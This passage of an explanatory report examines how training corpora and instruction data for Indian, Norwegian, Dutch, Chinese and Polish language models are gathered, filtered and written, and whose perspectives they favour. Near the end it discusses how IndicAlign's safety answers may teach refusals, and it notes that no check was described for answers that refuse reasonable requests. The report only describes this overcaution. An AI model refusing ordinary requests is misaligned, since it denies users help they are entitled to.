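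A language model can also write synthetic text directly in an Indian language. *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) compared this with translation from English. The team, at the Indian company Krutrim, generated 540 billion tokens in ten languages by five methods. In some of these, the model started from a document, a topic or a persona (a description of an imagined writer or reader). The team also varied the language of the instructions and source documents to see how each affected quality.

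*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) returns to translation on a larger scale. It presents Nemotron-Pretraining-Indic, a corpus that covers all 22 scheduled languages, including the eight for which Sangraha has no synthetic text. To test it, the researchers continued training a model on 100 billion tokens in each run, 45 billion of them in Indian languages, and varied the sources, the scripts and the amount of synthetic text. The tests covered twelve of the larger languages, which did not include Assamese or Manipuri.

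Generating text directly avoids depending on what English Wikimedia's editors selected, but the text takes on the patterns of the model that writes it. A model trained mostly on English and asked to write as a shopkeeper in Madurai will produce a portrayal shaped by that training. Starting from real Indian documents should help, but someone has to choose them.

### Norway's experiment with copyrighted text

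Newspapers and recent books are the obvious alternative to official and translated text, but publishers own them. In late 2023, Norwegian rights-holders wrote to their government to demand compensation if developers trained models on their work. The culture ministry told the National Library to find out how much this material contributes to the models. The library set up the Mímir project with two universities, and *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

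Few other institutions could have run the experiment, because Norwegian publishers must deposit copies of their work with the library, which has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. The team built two corpora. The "base" corpus had 40.1 billion words from the web, Wikipedia, government reports, computer code and works out of copyright. The "extended" corpus had 82.1 billion words, adding 26.1 billion from publishers' books and newspapers, plus enough foreign text to keep the balance between languages the same.

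The team trained one model from scratch on each corpus, then repeated both runs starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mainly on English. All four runs used the same number of tokens, so the models went through the base corpus about three times and the extended one about twice. The team then trained nine copies of the from-scratch base model for another 10,000 steps, each on a different selection of the publishers' material. Including four versions tuned on instruction data, the team scored 17 models on 28 Norwegian tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions.

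Among the models trained from scratch, the extended one scored 6.7% higher on average than the base one. Adding newspapers alone raised the score by 6.4%, compared with 3.2% for nonfiction books. Adding fiction lowered the score by 1.4%, although it made the model's writing more varied.

These comparisons have some weaknesses. The extended model was trained on twice as many different words, so part of its gain may come from variety of any kind. The nine copies had more training than the base model they were compared with, and no control copy was trained on ordinary text for the extra steps. Tests built around questions and summaries can detect few of the benefits that training on fiction might bring, and de la Rosa and colleagues themselves call for better tests.

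When training started from Mistral, the publishers' material made very little difference. The model may have already learned most of what the tests measured from the English text, or Mistral's undisclosed training data may have already included similar material. This is the result that matters most to a small country that can't afford to train a model from scratch.

The experiment measured skill and provides little evidence about values. Its most relevant category, fairness and truthfulness, included a test for bias by race, religion and gender. The paper's text ranks the extended model built on Mistral first in this category, but its ranking table puts the base model built on Mistral first and the extended one joint last.

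The team had always planned to release the base models and keep the models trained on publishers' text private. When it shared results showing how useful newspapers are, some rights-holders demanded a new reading of the agreements that covered newspapers already in the base corpus, and the team had to withhold the base models. It removed about a billion words of newspaper text, trained new models on what remained and released those under a permissive licence. The new models performed as well as the originals.

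### GPT-NL and the cost of asking permission

The Dutch, by contrast, asked permission first. GPT-NL is a national model built by three public bodies: the research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides computing to universities. The economic affairs ministry funds it, with a starting budget of €13.5 million. According to Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), the project began from a wish to find out how generative AI could work within privacy and copyright law.

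The GPT-NL team limits its public corpus to text that is out of copyright or carries a licence allowing any use, with at most a duty to credit the source (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-NL Public Corpus*). The team reasons that a court might treat a trained model as a derivative work of its training text. If so, a licence that forbids derivatives would forbid training, and a "share-alike" licence would oblige the team to release the model on the same terms. The corpus therefore excludes Wikipedia, which uses a share-alike licence.

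Most of the web is excluded too. European law lets developers mine public web pages unless the owner has opted out in a machine-readable way, but van Oort and colleagues say no available tool reliably finds every opt-out. They searched seven web crawls for pages with open licences and found 2.8 billion Dutch tokens. After removing doubtful sites and checking the largest remaining ones by hand, they kept 37 million words.

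Grouping the corpus's 36.4 billion Dutch tokens by origin shows what these rules leave:

| Kind of text | Dutch tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Municipal and provincial council documents | 14.1 | 39% |
| Other government, parliament, court and EU documents | 10.5 | 29% |
| YouTube transcripts translated from English and Spanish | 6.2 | 17% |
| Old books, newspapers and archives | 4.1 | 11% |
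| Sentences generated from the Wikidata database | 1.3 | 4% |
| Everything else, including the open web | 0.2 | under 1% |

Official documents make up 68% of the total, and private individuals and companies in the present-day Netherlands wrote almost none of the rest. The archive material is at least 100 years old, and van Oort and colleagues warn that it contains a lot of harmful content, which they kept for its historical value. Without further sources, a model would learn Dutch mainly from recent official documents, translated YouTube content and these archives.

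The project also licensed about 25 billion more Dutch tokens, which it doesn't publish. TNO announced in *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) that more than 30 national and regional news titles would supply over 20 billion of them. The deal covers the popular site NU.nl, RTL News and the radio station BNR, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). It also brings in quite different outlooks, since the publishers include the left-leaning weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Erdee, whose daily paper serves orthodox Protestants. GPT-NL's list of other contributors includes the central bank, a medical journal, several colleges and a travel-blog site.

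Including the licensed text reduces official documents from 68% to about 40% of the Dutch tokens, and news makes up about a third. This one agreement with the press changed the mixture more than any filter could have.

Suppliers also get some influence over the project. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) describes a content board that data suppliers may join, which TNO preferred to a one-off purchase of their text. KB, the national library, has been a member since 2024. The board gives organisations that own a lot of text influence that readers and freelance journalists have no comparable way to get.

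The sharpest criticism comes from Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026), in which Paul Keller argues that the project gives up far more than the law requires. He thinks the worry about Wikipedia's licence is almost certainly mistaken. He compares GPT-NL with Apertus, a Swiss public model trained on the open web after its makers removed the pages of owners who had opted out. The smaller version of Apertus beat GPT-NL on all four Dutch tests he examined, and GPT-NL did barely better than guessing on factual knowledge.

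Keller says this is not a controlled test. Apertus had a larger and different corpus, and GPT-NL's scores date from before its instruction training. GPT-NL's makers also want a model that summarises, simplifies and extracts information from documents the user supplies, rather than a store of facts. But Keller puts it at the bottom of the practical range for summarising too, whereas TNO says it summarises better than older models such as GPT-3.

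GPT-NL's performance matters for values because if civil servants find the model too weak and go back to an American one, the careful choice of GPT-NL's sources will not affect what citizens read. The publishers would also lose income, because they are paid nothing in advance and receive only a share of half the net licence revenue.

### Why official text gets in without a plan

Municipal council documents became TNO's largest Dutch source because they were the easiest to get in bulk, not because anyone there wanted to teach a model a council's outlook. Councils must publish their papers and have little commercial reason to restrict them, and a single collection covers authorities across the country. The press agreement, by contrast, came roughly two years into the project and required talks about what would happen to the articles inside the model.

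Copyright also rules out much of the text that could be used instead of official documents. It typically lasts for 70 years after an author's death, so text that is free to use tends to be either official or very old. The stricter a project is about permission, the more it depends on those two kinds. Sangraha, which includes text crawled from thousands of news sites and blogs, has a small share of official text in its larger languages. The GPT-NL project refused to crawl without permission, and its public corpus is two-thirds official text. Two projects in different countries can't prove the rule, but the mechanism is simple enough that it probably applies elsewhere.

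Safety checks can also give official text more weight in training. The GPT-NL team rates each dataset for risk and generally repeats the riskier ones less often during training. Century-old letters full of insults are likely to rate as riskier than planning notices. If so, official text makes up a larger share of training than of the corpus. The official collections also overlap, and van Oort and colleagues did not remove duplicates across them, so a model may be trained on the same council paper several times.

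Convenience also decides which official sources a dataset includes. Sangraha has 8,405 documents from the legislature of Karnataka, seven from Rajasthan's and none from that of Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state. It has 681 textbooks from Nagaland and 76 from Maharashtra, which has more than 50 times as many people. These differences probably reflect which offices had put usable files online, since they make no sense as a judgement about whose politics or schooling matters.

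Official text varies, and some of it is good material for a model that is supposed to be fair. Council papers record objections and lost votes, and court rulings set out both sides' arguments. But all of it is written from an institution's point of view. A tenant's broken boiler appears as a complaint that an officer has handled, usually described in the standard language, whatever words the tenant used. A newspaper might tell the same story from the tenant's point of view.

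Developers generally have to pay for that second version, negotiate for it or rely on a legal exception, while the official version is free and sometimes already translated. Few private broadcasters would translate a monthly talk into 13 languages and give away the transcripts, but for a head of government this is ordinary publicity.

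## Filtering the text

AI4Bharat cleaned its web pages, scans and transcripts with Setu, a program that deletes noise, obscenity and repetition. AI4Bharat's *Setu* describes four stages: preparing the documents, cleaning them and identifying their language, filtering out the bad ones, and removing duplicates. The code is public under a permissive licence, so anyone can read the rules, but it is harder to find out what they removed. *IndicLLMSuite* counts the losses at several steps but hardly describes the discarded writing, so the claim that Setu loses dialect or advice on sexual health is mostly a reasoned guess.

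### From page to document

Setu extracts the main text of a web page with an open-source tool, trafilatura. It then deletes any stretch of web text that doesn't end in a punctuation mark, which removes menus and clickbait, and discards documents with too many symbols, including emoji. Newspaper prose passes both rules easily, but a poem, or a forum post by someone who never types the vertical stroke that ends a Hindi sentence, probably doesn't.

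AI4Bharat dropped scanned PDFs from the Internet Archive with fewer than 25 pages, because these are often glossaries, comics, bills or receipts, and those with more than 2,000, because of limits on the text-recognition software. These page limits removed 69% of the readable Hindi PDFs and 63% of the Malayalam ones, but only 10% of the Sanskrit ones. Few books run to 2,000 pages, so nearly all of the PDFs removed must have been short publications, which can also be political pamphlets, parish leaflets or children's stories. The figures may be unreliable, because the Assamese and Odia totals in the same table rise after a later filter, even though a filter can only remove documents.

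From the remaining PDFs, Setu drops pages with large horizontal or vertical gaps. AI4Bharat meant this to remove indexes, title pages and comic strips, but it may also remove verse and play scripts, which leave much of the page blank too.

### Which language is it?

Setu runs three language-identification programs on each document. It uses the answer from IndicLID, a program made for Indian languages, unless the other two confidently agree on a different language. AI4Bharat chose this method after comparing IndicLID's answers with the labels on up to 200,000 documents per language in the web corpus mC4. The answers and labels differed most often for languages that share a script, such as Hindi, Marathi and Nepali.

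The filtering programs will probably label a Bhojpuri story as Hindi or discard it. A message that switches between Hindi and English mid-sentence gives them conflicting evidence, and even if they keep it, a single label hides the mixture.

Language labels in a web corpus can be wrong for most of the documents in a language. HPLT, an academic consortium that had EU research funding from 2022 to 2025, built a web corpus of 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 combinations of language and script. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), Oepen, Arefev and colleagues had fluent speakers read random samples in 23 languages. They estimate that 0–4% of the Hindi documents are in the wrong language, compared with 19–31% of the Asturian ones and 66–75% of the Bosnian ones. Most of the documents labelled Bosnian are in Serbian, and the Asturian dataset often contains Spanish. A model trained on these datasets would learn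 some Serbian usage as Bosnian and some Spanish usage as Asturian.

### Offensive words

Setu next calculates the share of a document's words that appear on a list of obscene and offensive terms, and discards the document if that share is too high. AI4Bharat compiled and published the list, which covers Indian languages.

Because the rule measures listed words as a share of the text, short documents are at greater risk of removal. If the limit were 1%, the filter would remove a clinic's 200-word answer about contraception that used a listed word four times (2%), but keep a 2,000-word magazine article that also used it four times (0.2%). A survivor's short account of abuse is also at risk because it has to name what happened. Insults that avoid the listed words pass. AI4Bharat acknowledges that the list misses some toxic text and sometimes flags harmless text, but it doesn't give a rate for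 either error.

The word filter that caused the losses in C4, the English corpus mentioned earlier, dropped any page containing even one listed word. Setu's rule is therefore milder, at least for long documents.

A classifier, a model trained to judge a whole passage, should do better than a word list. *UnityAI-Guard* (Beniwal, Venkat and colleagues, 2025) presents toxicity classifiers for Hindi, Telugu, Marathi, Urdu, Punjabi and Tamil, trained on about 568,000 examples. Unpaid student volunteers, two native speakers for each language, checked another 30,000 test examples by hand. They used the categories of Llama Guard, a safety model from the American company Meta, so the definition of toxic text in these languages came partly from abroad. The team also labelled text as toxic whenever it contained certain words, so a word list still shapes what the classifiers learn.

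Based on the published scores, the largest model wrongly flagged about 14% of the 2,500 harmless Tamil examples. It caught 74% of the 2,500 toxic examples, or 1,850. About 84% of everything it flagged was toxic, so it flagged roughly 2,208 examples in all, of which 358 were harmless. The same calculation gives about 3% for Telugu, 9% for both Hindi and Marathi, 17% for Urdu and 20% for Punjabi.

A filter that discarded a fifth of all harmless Punjabi text would badly damage a corpus. The rate would probably be lower on ordinary web pages, because the team gathered its examples partly by searching for keywords, which turns up a lot of harmless text that looks toxic. The team designed the classifiers to moderate online content and warns that false positives could silence legitimate speech.

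Some of that speech would be political. Three of the paper's four examples of toxic text concern politics. The mildest complains of a "cunning" chief minister, and the classifier seems to have given it a low score. Beniwal and colleagues also point out that some North Indian surnames can seem offensive to South Indian readers, and vice versa, so they use a separate model for each language. A single word list for the whole country could remove pages because of the names of the people in them.

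### Short, repetitive and duplicated text

Setu also discards documents that have very few lines, short lines on average, too many repeated phrases, or too many characters from outside the Latin and Indian scripts. In one mistake that AI4Bharat describes, the script rule flagged a Hindi page of mental-arithmetic tricks because of its mathematical signs. Official text can fail too, such as the page of family court notices that AI4Bharat gives as its example for the line-count rule. Songs with refrains, litanies and many folk tales repeat phrases on purpose, so the repetition rules probably remove some of them.

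AI4Bharat measured the combined effect of these rules and the word list by running Setu over CulturaX, a web collection that its makers had already cleaned. The filtering stage removed 7.9% of the documents but only 2.7% of the words. The documents it removed averaged about 146 words and those it kept about 449, so the stage mostly removes short texts.

Losses varied widely by language. Hindi lost 5% of its documents at this stage, Manipuri lost 92%, and Kashmiri lost 98%, going from 3,440 documents to 61. The discarded Kashmiri documents averaged about ten words, so many were surely fragments or mislabeled scraps of other languages. Still, the discarded documents together contained nearly two-thirds of the Kashmiri words that Setu had found.

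Setu's last stage looks for near-duplicates. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and estimates how many of these runs two documents share. If the shared runs make up at least 70% of all the distinct runs in the pair, Setu treats the documents as copies. AI4Bharat reports that this stage removed more text than any other, because Indian news sites carry many of the same stories.

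Removing copies should reduce the weight of official text. If 40 sites reprint a ministry's press release almost word for word, the cleaned corpus will contain it about once. HPLT's figures show a similar effect on Wikipedia. In the previous version of the corpus, which removed duplicates only within each crawl, Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 of the language datasets. After HPLT removed duplicates across all crawls for most languages, the number of such datasets fell to seven. But removing copies can't help much when there is little other text to keep. In up to 25 datasets, many of them for African languages, more than half of the documents still come from biblical sites.

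### The perplexity filter

All these rules check surface features of a document. The perplexity filter compares the document's wording with that of text AI4Bharat has already accepted. To build the unverified part of Sangraha, AI4Bharat applied the filter to each language in two existing web collections, CulturaX and MADLAD-400.

1. It took a random sample of 200,000 documents from the verified part, whose sources its staff and volunteers had approved.
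2. It trained a 5-gram model on them. Such a model estimates the probability of each word from the four words before it, using counts of how often such sequences occur.
3. It scored another 100,000 verified documents with the model, sorted them by perplexity and took the 80th percentile as the cut-off.
4. It scored every document in the two web collections and discarded those above the cut-off.

The perplexity of a document with $N$ words is

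$$PP = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid \text{previous four words})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means the model predicts the text about as well as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time. AI4Bharat's model scores pieces of words, but perplexity works the same way.

Take an invented sentence of four words, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, and

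$$PP = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 0.0001\right) = 10$$

Now suppose the writer spells the third word as people pronounce it in her district. This spelling is rare in the model's training data, so the probability of the third word falls to 0.0002. The fourth word follows a rare sequence, so its probability falls to 0.001. The product is 0.00000001 and the perplexity is 100. The sentence means the same as before, but it would now fail a cut-off of 60.

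One odd spelling barely changes the perplexity of a long article, because the formula averages over all the words, but dialect tends to run through a whole text. If a dialect makes one word in ten a thousand times less likely, it multiplies the document's perplexity by $1000^{1/10}$, or about two. A Hindi page that would otherwise score 230, the mean for the Hindi web documents, would then score about 460 and fail the Hindi cut-off of 379. A Telugu page at the Telugu mean of 139 would rise to about 280 and still pass the Telugu cut-off of 377.

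AI4Bharat's approved sources set the standard of quality for the rest of the web, so official prose is part of that standard. In Sanskrit, the filter probably compares web pages with scanned library books.

Setting the cut-off at the 80th percentile also means that a fifth of the approved text would fail the filter. AI4Bharat doesn't apply the filter to that text, so it keeps an unusual story from an approved site but would remove the same story if it appeared only in CulturaX. A higher cut-off lets more documents in, so *IndicLLMSuite* seems to have the effect backwards when it suggests that a higher percentile would favour quality over volume.

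The table gives the share of documents that the filter removed, recalculated from AI4Bharat's counts before and after filtering.

| Language | Documents scored | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malayalam | 1,723,524 | 41.3% |
| Nepali | 1,625,754 | 40.8% |
| Punjabi | 302,421 | 35.5% |
| Odia | 61,692 | 28.2% |
| Assamese | 25,617 | 27.0% |
| Marathi | 1,322,324 | 20.5% |
| Kannada | 748,914 | 16.7% |
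| Tamil | 2,416,008 | 13.5% |
| Hindi | 19,362,407 | 10.8% |
| Sanskrit | 3,332 | 10.2% |
| Urdu | 1,502,769 | 8.7% |
| Gujarati | 640,843 | 8.4% |
| Bengali | 6,838,196 | 8.2% |
| Telugu | 930,407 | 3.4% |
| All | 37,504,208 | 13.6% |

The 9.1% rate for Kannada doesn't match the paper's counts. The paper's other rates agree with the table, apart from rounding.

The filter was designed to fail 20% of the approved documents, but in eight of the 14 languages it failed a smaller share of the web documents, which is odd for a test of quality. Part of the explanation may be that the web collections had already been cleaned, which in CulturaX included a perplexity filter. The approved text contains scanned books with old spellings and recognition errors, as well as software-generated speech transcripts.

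Scans may also explain some of the differences in how many documents each language lost. Errors and old spellings in the approved documents raise the cut-off, which makes the filter more lenient towards web text. Nepali and Malayalam have hardly any PDF text in their verified parts (1% and 3% of tokens), and they lost the most documents. Urdu (49%), Bengali (39%) and Gujarati (34%) have much more, and each lost less than 9%. Odia and Assamese don't fit this pattern, since they have plenty of PDF text but still lost over a quarter of their documents. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to conclude from the filter's results that two-fifths of the Malayalam web is badly written.

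The filter removes some junk. The highest score in Odia was 166,311, which suggests garbled characters or another language. The lowest score in Urdu was 2.4. Text that predictable is more likely to be boilerplate than good prose, but the filter has no lower limit, so the text passes.

Text in some small languages never reached this filter. After Setu had cleaned CulturaX, 76,000 Sindhi documents with 75 million words remained, but the unverified part of Sangraha has no Sindhi, and the paper doesn't explain why. At AI4Bharat's rates of 1.3 to 2.8 tokens per word, those documents could have added 100 to 210 million tokens to Sangraha's 258 million in Sindhi, unless they duplicated its verified text.

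### Whose writing counts as good

Developers have known for some time that quality filters can favour the writing of some social groups over others. Many use quality classifiers as well as perplexity filters. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a developer trains the classifier on good examples, such as Wikipedia pages, and bad ones, such as spam, then keeps the web pages that resemble the good examples. The survey also reports an earlier finding that such classifiers may remove good writing in dialect, in colloquial language and in the speech of particular social groups. Encyclopaedia entries are rarely written in a conversational style, so a classifier trained on them can score conversational writing as low quality.

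*Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model-Based Data Selection* (2025) is more explicit about its standard, defining high-quality text as structured and rich in knowledge. The researchers filtered the web corpus FineWeb2 by this definition and released the result in 20 languages. In their tests, models trained on as little as 15% of the tokens performed about as well as models trained on the baseline data.

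This result is attractive for a country with a small computing budget. But a developer who follows it may discard 85% of the text. Jokes, quarrels, gossip and family letters are unlikely to count as structured or rich in knowledge, yet a model could learn from them how people address an aunt or refuse an invitation. Tests of knowledge and comprehension wouldn't detect much of the loss if this writing were discarded.

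The choice of examples matters even when the definition of quality stays the same. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that the performance of the resulting language models varied with the random sample of good examples used. The paper infers that the particular examples strongly influence which fields of knowledge the filter selects. Using every available good example didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then separated good text from ordinary web text less sharply. The paper recommends carefully choosing a representative set of examples.

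This evidence concerns subjects and test scores, and it doesn't show that a filter for Indian languages disadvantages a caste, a region or a gender. The argument that it does rests on the English precedents and on how the filters work. Since Setu's code and word list are public, a direct test would be fairly easy. Someone could collect a few thousand pages each of dialect fiction, sexual-health advice, survivors' testimony and standard news, matched for length, run them through the program and compare how many pages of each kind the filter keeps.

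### HPLT's scores

HPLT leaves more of the filtering decisions to developers. It scores each document on things like length, odd characters and how consistently the text is in one language, then publishes the documents in groups by score, from 5 to 10. For 104 languages it also labels the register, or kind of writing, such as a news report or a description meant to sell something. A developer can take only the top group, or keep lower-scoring blogs and leave out advertisements.

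Scoring texts is better than silently deleting them, because people can still examine a low-scoring text and argue for it. But scoring still favors some kinds of text. A page that mixes Catalan and Spanish, for example, will probably score lower because of the mixture. Oepen and colleagues report that training on higher-scoring text can improve a model, so many developers will presumably start with the highest-scoring text.

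Their hand checks show how little readers agree about what good text is. Readers marked documents as unnatural if they looked like lists of search terms, boilerplate or obvious machine translation. One Czech reader marked 34% of documents this way and another marked 1%. Pornography made up under 2% of the documents in most languages.

### A filter with stated political aims

Any political preference in Setu or HPLT is a side effect, but China's rules for training data list political content that developers must remove. The rules are in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025. It defines "illegal and unhealthy" information by 29 types of risk. Removing many of these, such as ethnic hatred, defamation and breach of copyright, would be uncontroversial elsewhere. But the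 first group, violations of core socialist values, also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, undermining national unity and "harming the national image".

The standard applies first to whole sources, which can be websites, suppliers or open datasets, and then to documents. The developer must check a random sample from a source before collecting from it, and another sample afterwards. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not use the source. The developer must then filter all the remaining data, using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers and manual checks. In the final assessment, at least 96% of a random sample of 4,000 or more items must pass a manual check, and at least 98% of a larger sample must pass an automatic check.

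The 5% rule can remove far more than the forbidden text. If 600 of a news site's 10,000 articles break the rules, a developer loses all 10,000, including the 9,400 that are allowed. If only 400 break them, the developer can keep the site after removing whatever the filters catch. An editor who wants to remain in the training data therefore has a reason to keep criticism rare, though probably few editors think about this yet.

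A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), repeats the 5% limit and requires separate keyword lists and classifiers for each language. Developers who use foreign data must combine it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data. The text in each language must come from at least two sources, each supplying at least 1% of it. Taken literally, the 1% minimum allows no more than 100 sources per language and excludes most personal blogs, though a developer could perhaps count a large open dataset as one source. In a language with few websites, such as Tibetan, excluding a single source for exceeding the 5% limit could remove much of the available text.

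The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the services standard and a 2024 draft of its companion. CSET's introduction to the draft, *Cybersecurity Technology*, points out that safety in the draft includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. CSET is unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the services standard while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

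China's standard is more open than Setu about its purpose, but it doesn't include the words that would get a page removed. It lists the forbidden subjects, and each company builds its own list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it every week. AI4Bharat's list is public, so a Hindi speaker can look up whether the name of a body part is on it.

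## Writing the example answers and refusals

Developers use example answers to teach a chatbot how to respond to, for instance, a woman whose parents object to her marrying someone from another caste. Filtering can remove hostile articles about such marriages from the training data, but it can't teach the chatbot what to say. Developers need relatively few example answers. The safety answers that AI4Bharat released for Indian languages total about 10 million words per language, less than 0.1 per cent of the Hindi text in Sangraha.

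A small number of example answers can have a large effect because each pairs the kind of request users make with one approved reply. A web corpus contains few such exchanges, and websites contradict one another. Refusals are especially easy to teach because if training makes "I can't help with that" the most likely opening, the model tends to continue refusing, whatever it learned about the subject in pretraining.

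Later training can change the political slant of a model built by someone else. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the publisher Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen3.5, an open Chinese model. On the team's test of political neutrality, Qwen3.5 scored 51.5 out of 100. Snowdon, a version retrained to hold different values, scored 85.3, and the finished Thomson model scored 97.3. Thomson's final training run cost under $450,000, which many ministries could afford, though the whole development cost about $40 million. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of example answers, because the team worked on several stages of training. The new values may also have hurt performance on tests with hostile prompts, where Snowdon scored 78.8 and Qwen3.5 scored 95.9.

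### Who wrote IndicAlign

IndicAlign is AI4Bharat's instruction data, which it released together with Sangraha. *IndicLLMSuite* puts its size at 74.7 million pairs, but 74.3 million of these are vocabulary and grammar exercises. AI4Bharat wrote 105 templates, such as a request for a synonym, and filled them from a dictionary database. These pairs carry few opinions. The other 588,500 pairs are the ones that teach a chatbot how to behave:

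| Component | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Wiki-Chat | Llama 2 and Mixtral | Llama 2 and Mixtral | 202,000 |
| Wiki-Conv | Llama 2 | Llama 2 | 144,000 |
| Toxic Matrix | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 | 90,300 |
| Anudesh | Indian users | Llama 2 | 43,300 |
| HH-RLHF-Translated | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Llama 2 | 32,600 |
| Indic ShareLlama | ChatGPT users | Llama 2 | 21,100 |
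| WikiHow | wikiHow contributors | wikiHow contributors | 20,300 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | 19,900 |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 15,000 |

Llama 2, from the American company Meta, wrote about 72% of these answers. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, wrote another 18%. People wrote only 9%, for an American software company, an international volunteer project and a how-to website. Software then translated the English answers into 14 Indian languages, or more for Anudesh, and respelled the translations in Roman letters.

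AI4Bharat had practical reasons for this. In early 2024 no model could write good answers directly in most Indian languages, and OpenAI's terms restricted the use of ChatGPT's answers for training, so the team used models with permissive licences. It tried to make the content Indian by basing Wiki-Conv and Wiki-Chat on English Wikipedia articles about India and by prompting Llama 2 to set its ShareLlama answers in an Indian context. A conversation about the Chola dynasty therefore contains Indian facts, but its emphasis, length and any warnings came from Llama 2 or Mixtral.

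### How a refusal reached Hindi

The safety part of IndicAlign has about 123,000 prompt-answer pairs, and Llama 2 wrote every answer. The smaller share comes from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released to train models to be helpful and harmless, in which people talk to a chatbot and choose the better of two replies. AI4Bharat kept only the roughly 169,000 opening messages and discarded the people's choices. It then used Llama 2 to label each message as toxic or not and explain why. Llama 2 flagged about 32,000 messages (19%) as toxic, and its explanation for each one became the "answer" to that message.

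This produces odd replies. In the instructions that AI4Bharat gave Llama 2, the example reason for flagging a question about robbing banks begins, "The prompt expresses a positive sentiment towards a criminal activity". A chatbot trained on such pairs may answer a user who asks about robbing banks with a moderator's report instead of a reply addressed to the user. AI4Bharat argues that the reasons teach a model what kinds of content are inappropriate, which is plausible. But Llama 2 wrote the reasons and also decided which messages needed one.

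For the larger share, Toxic Matrix, AI4Bharat combined three lists: the type of harm, the group it targets and the style of the request. Here is how one pair might come about, using entries from the lists:

1. A program draws "harassment on accent", "South Indians" and "role-play" at random, one of 100,000 such combinations.
2. Mistral 7B, a model with comparatively weak safety training, receives a definition of each entry and writes five toxic prompts. One might ask the chatbot to play a Delhi manager mocking a Tamil colleague's Hindi.
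3. AI4Bharat samples roughly one prompt per combination from a pool of about 490,000.
4. Llama 2 answers in English, normally by refusing and giving a reason.
5. IndicTrans2 translates the prompt and the answer into 14 languages.

Nobody from Tamil Nadu or Delhi has a say in the answer. Whether the chatbot treats the joke as rude, as bullying or as an old political grievance about Hindi depends on Llama 2's training in California. IndicTrans2 sets how politely the chatbot refuses, just as it sets the politeness of the translated Wikimedia text.

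The paper prints only examples from the lists. The types of harm include fraud, kidnapping, vaccine misinformation, suicidal thoughts, ethnic insults, and harassment over accent or appearance. Some of the target groups are regional, such as Bengalis, Gujaratis and South Indians. Religion appears at least indirectly, through "Sardarjis", a colloquial name for turbaned Sikh men. None of the printed examples mentions caste, although the full lists may include it. The other printed groups, such as adolescents, heterosexuals and children with disabilities, could come from a list made in any country.

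AI4Bharat also gives an example of a good answer to the loaded question of whether false accusations of sexual harassment are a bigger problem than harassment itself. The answer cites the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An Indian lawyer would more likely mention the complaints committees that a 2013 law requires in workplaces with ten or more employees. Translating the American answer into Odia lets a woman in Bhubaneswar read it but doesn't make it much more useful to her.

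The team presents this work as a first step. It assumes that Meta trained Llama 2 well on safety, and it warns that the method can produce nonsensical prompts, which could harm a model's behaviour on other tasks. It doesn't describe any check for answers that refuse reasonable requests.

### Indian questions, American answers

Anudesh is the part of IndicAlign with the most direct Indian involvement. AI4Bharat built a website where people talked to Llama 2 while following an instruction. Each instruction set an intent, such as seeking a recommendation, and a domain, such as Indian festivals, family relationships or politics. It also told users whether to write in English, in an Indian language (in its own script or in Roman letters), or in a mix of the two. Sometimes users could ask whatever they liked.

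Llama 2 was weak in Indian languages, so software translated each question into English and the answer back. The average question has 12 words and the average answer 149, so Llama 2 supplied about 92% of the text. Instruction training normally adjusts a model only towards the answers, so thousands of Indian questions about festivals teach the model when to produce a certain kind of reply without changing what the reply contains.

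The questions aren't a representative sample of India either. Users came mainly from Karnataka, Maharashtra and Tamil Nadu. Few were from the north-eastern states, and few were older people. A website that collects typed questions tends to draw this mix of users.

### Poland's annotators

PLLuM is a family of Polish models that six research institutions built with money from Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) reports 77,574 instruction pairs. Annotators wrote or adapted 38,106 of them (49%), including several thousand that they translated and rewrote from English datasets. Programs converted another 33,789 from existing datasets, mostly Polish ones, for tasks such as judging the tone of a review. Models generated the remaining 5,679, and the team kept this share low partly to avoid copying the models' biases.

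Like AI4Bharat, the team also tried machine translation as a shortcut. It translated English preference data into Polish, had large models correct the translations and then had people check them. Only about 5% passed, mostly because meanings had drifted or the language was unnatural. This is worrying for IndicAlign, whose answers were machine-translated into languages with much less training data than Polish. However, the two teams used different translation systems, and the Polish checkers may have been strict.

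For the preference data, 33 trained annotators wrote most of the prompts and adapted some of the rest from American datasets, again including HH-RLHF. Several open models answered each prompt, and people judged the answers. Version 4 of the dataset has 57,374 pairs, though the paper's abstract gives a total of 100,000.

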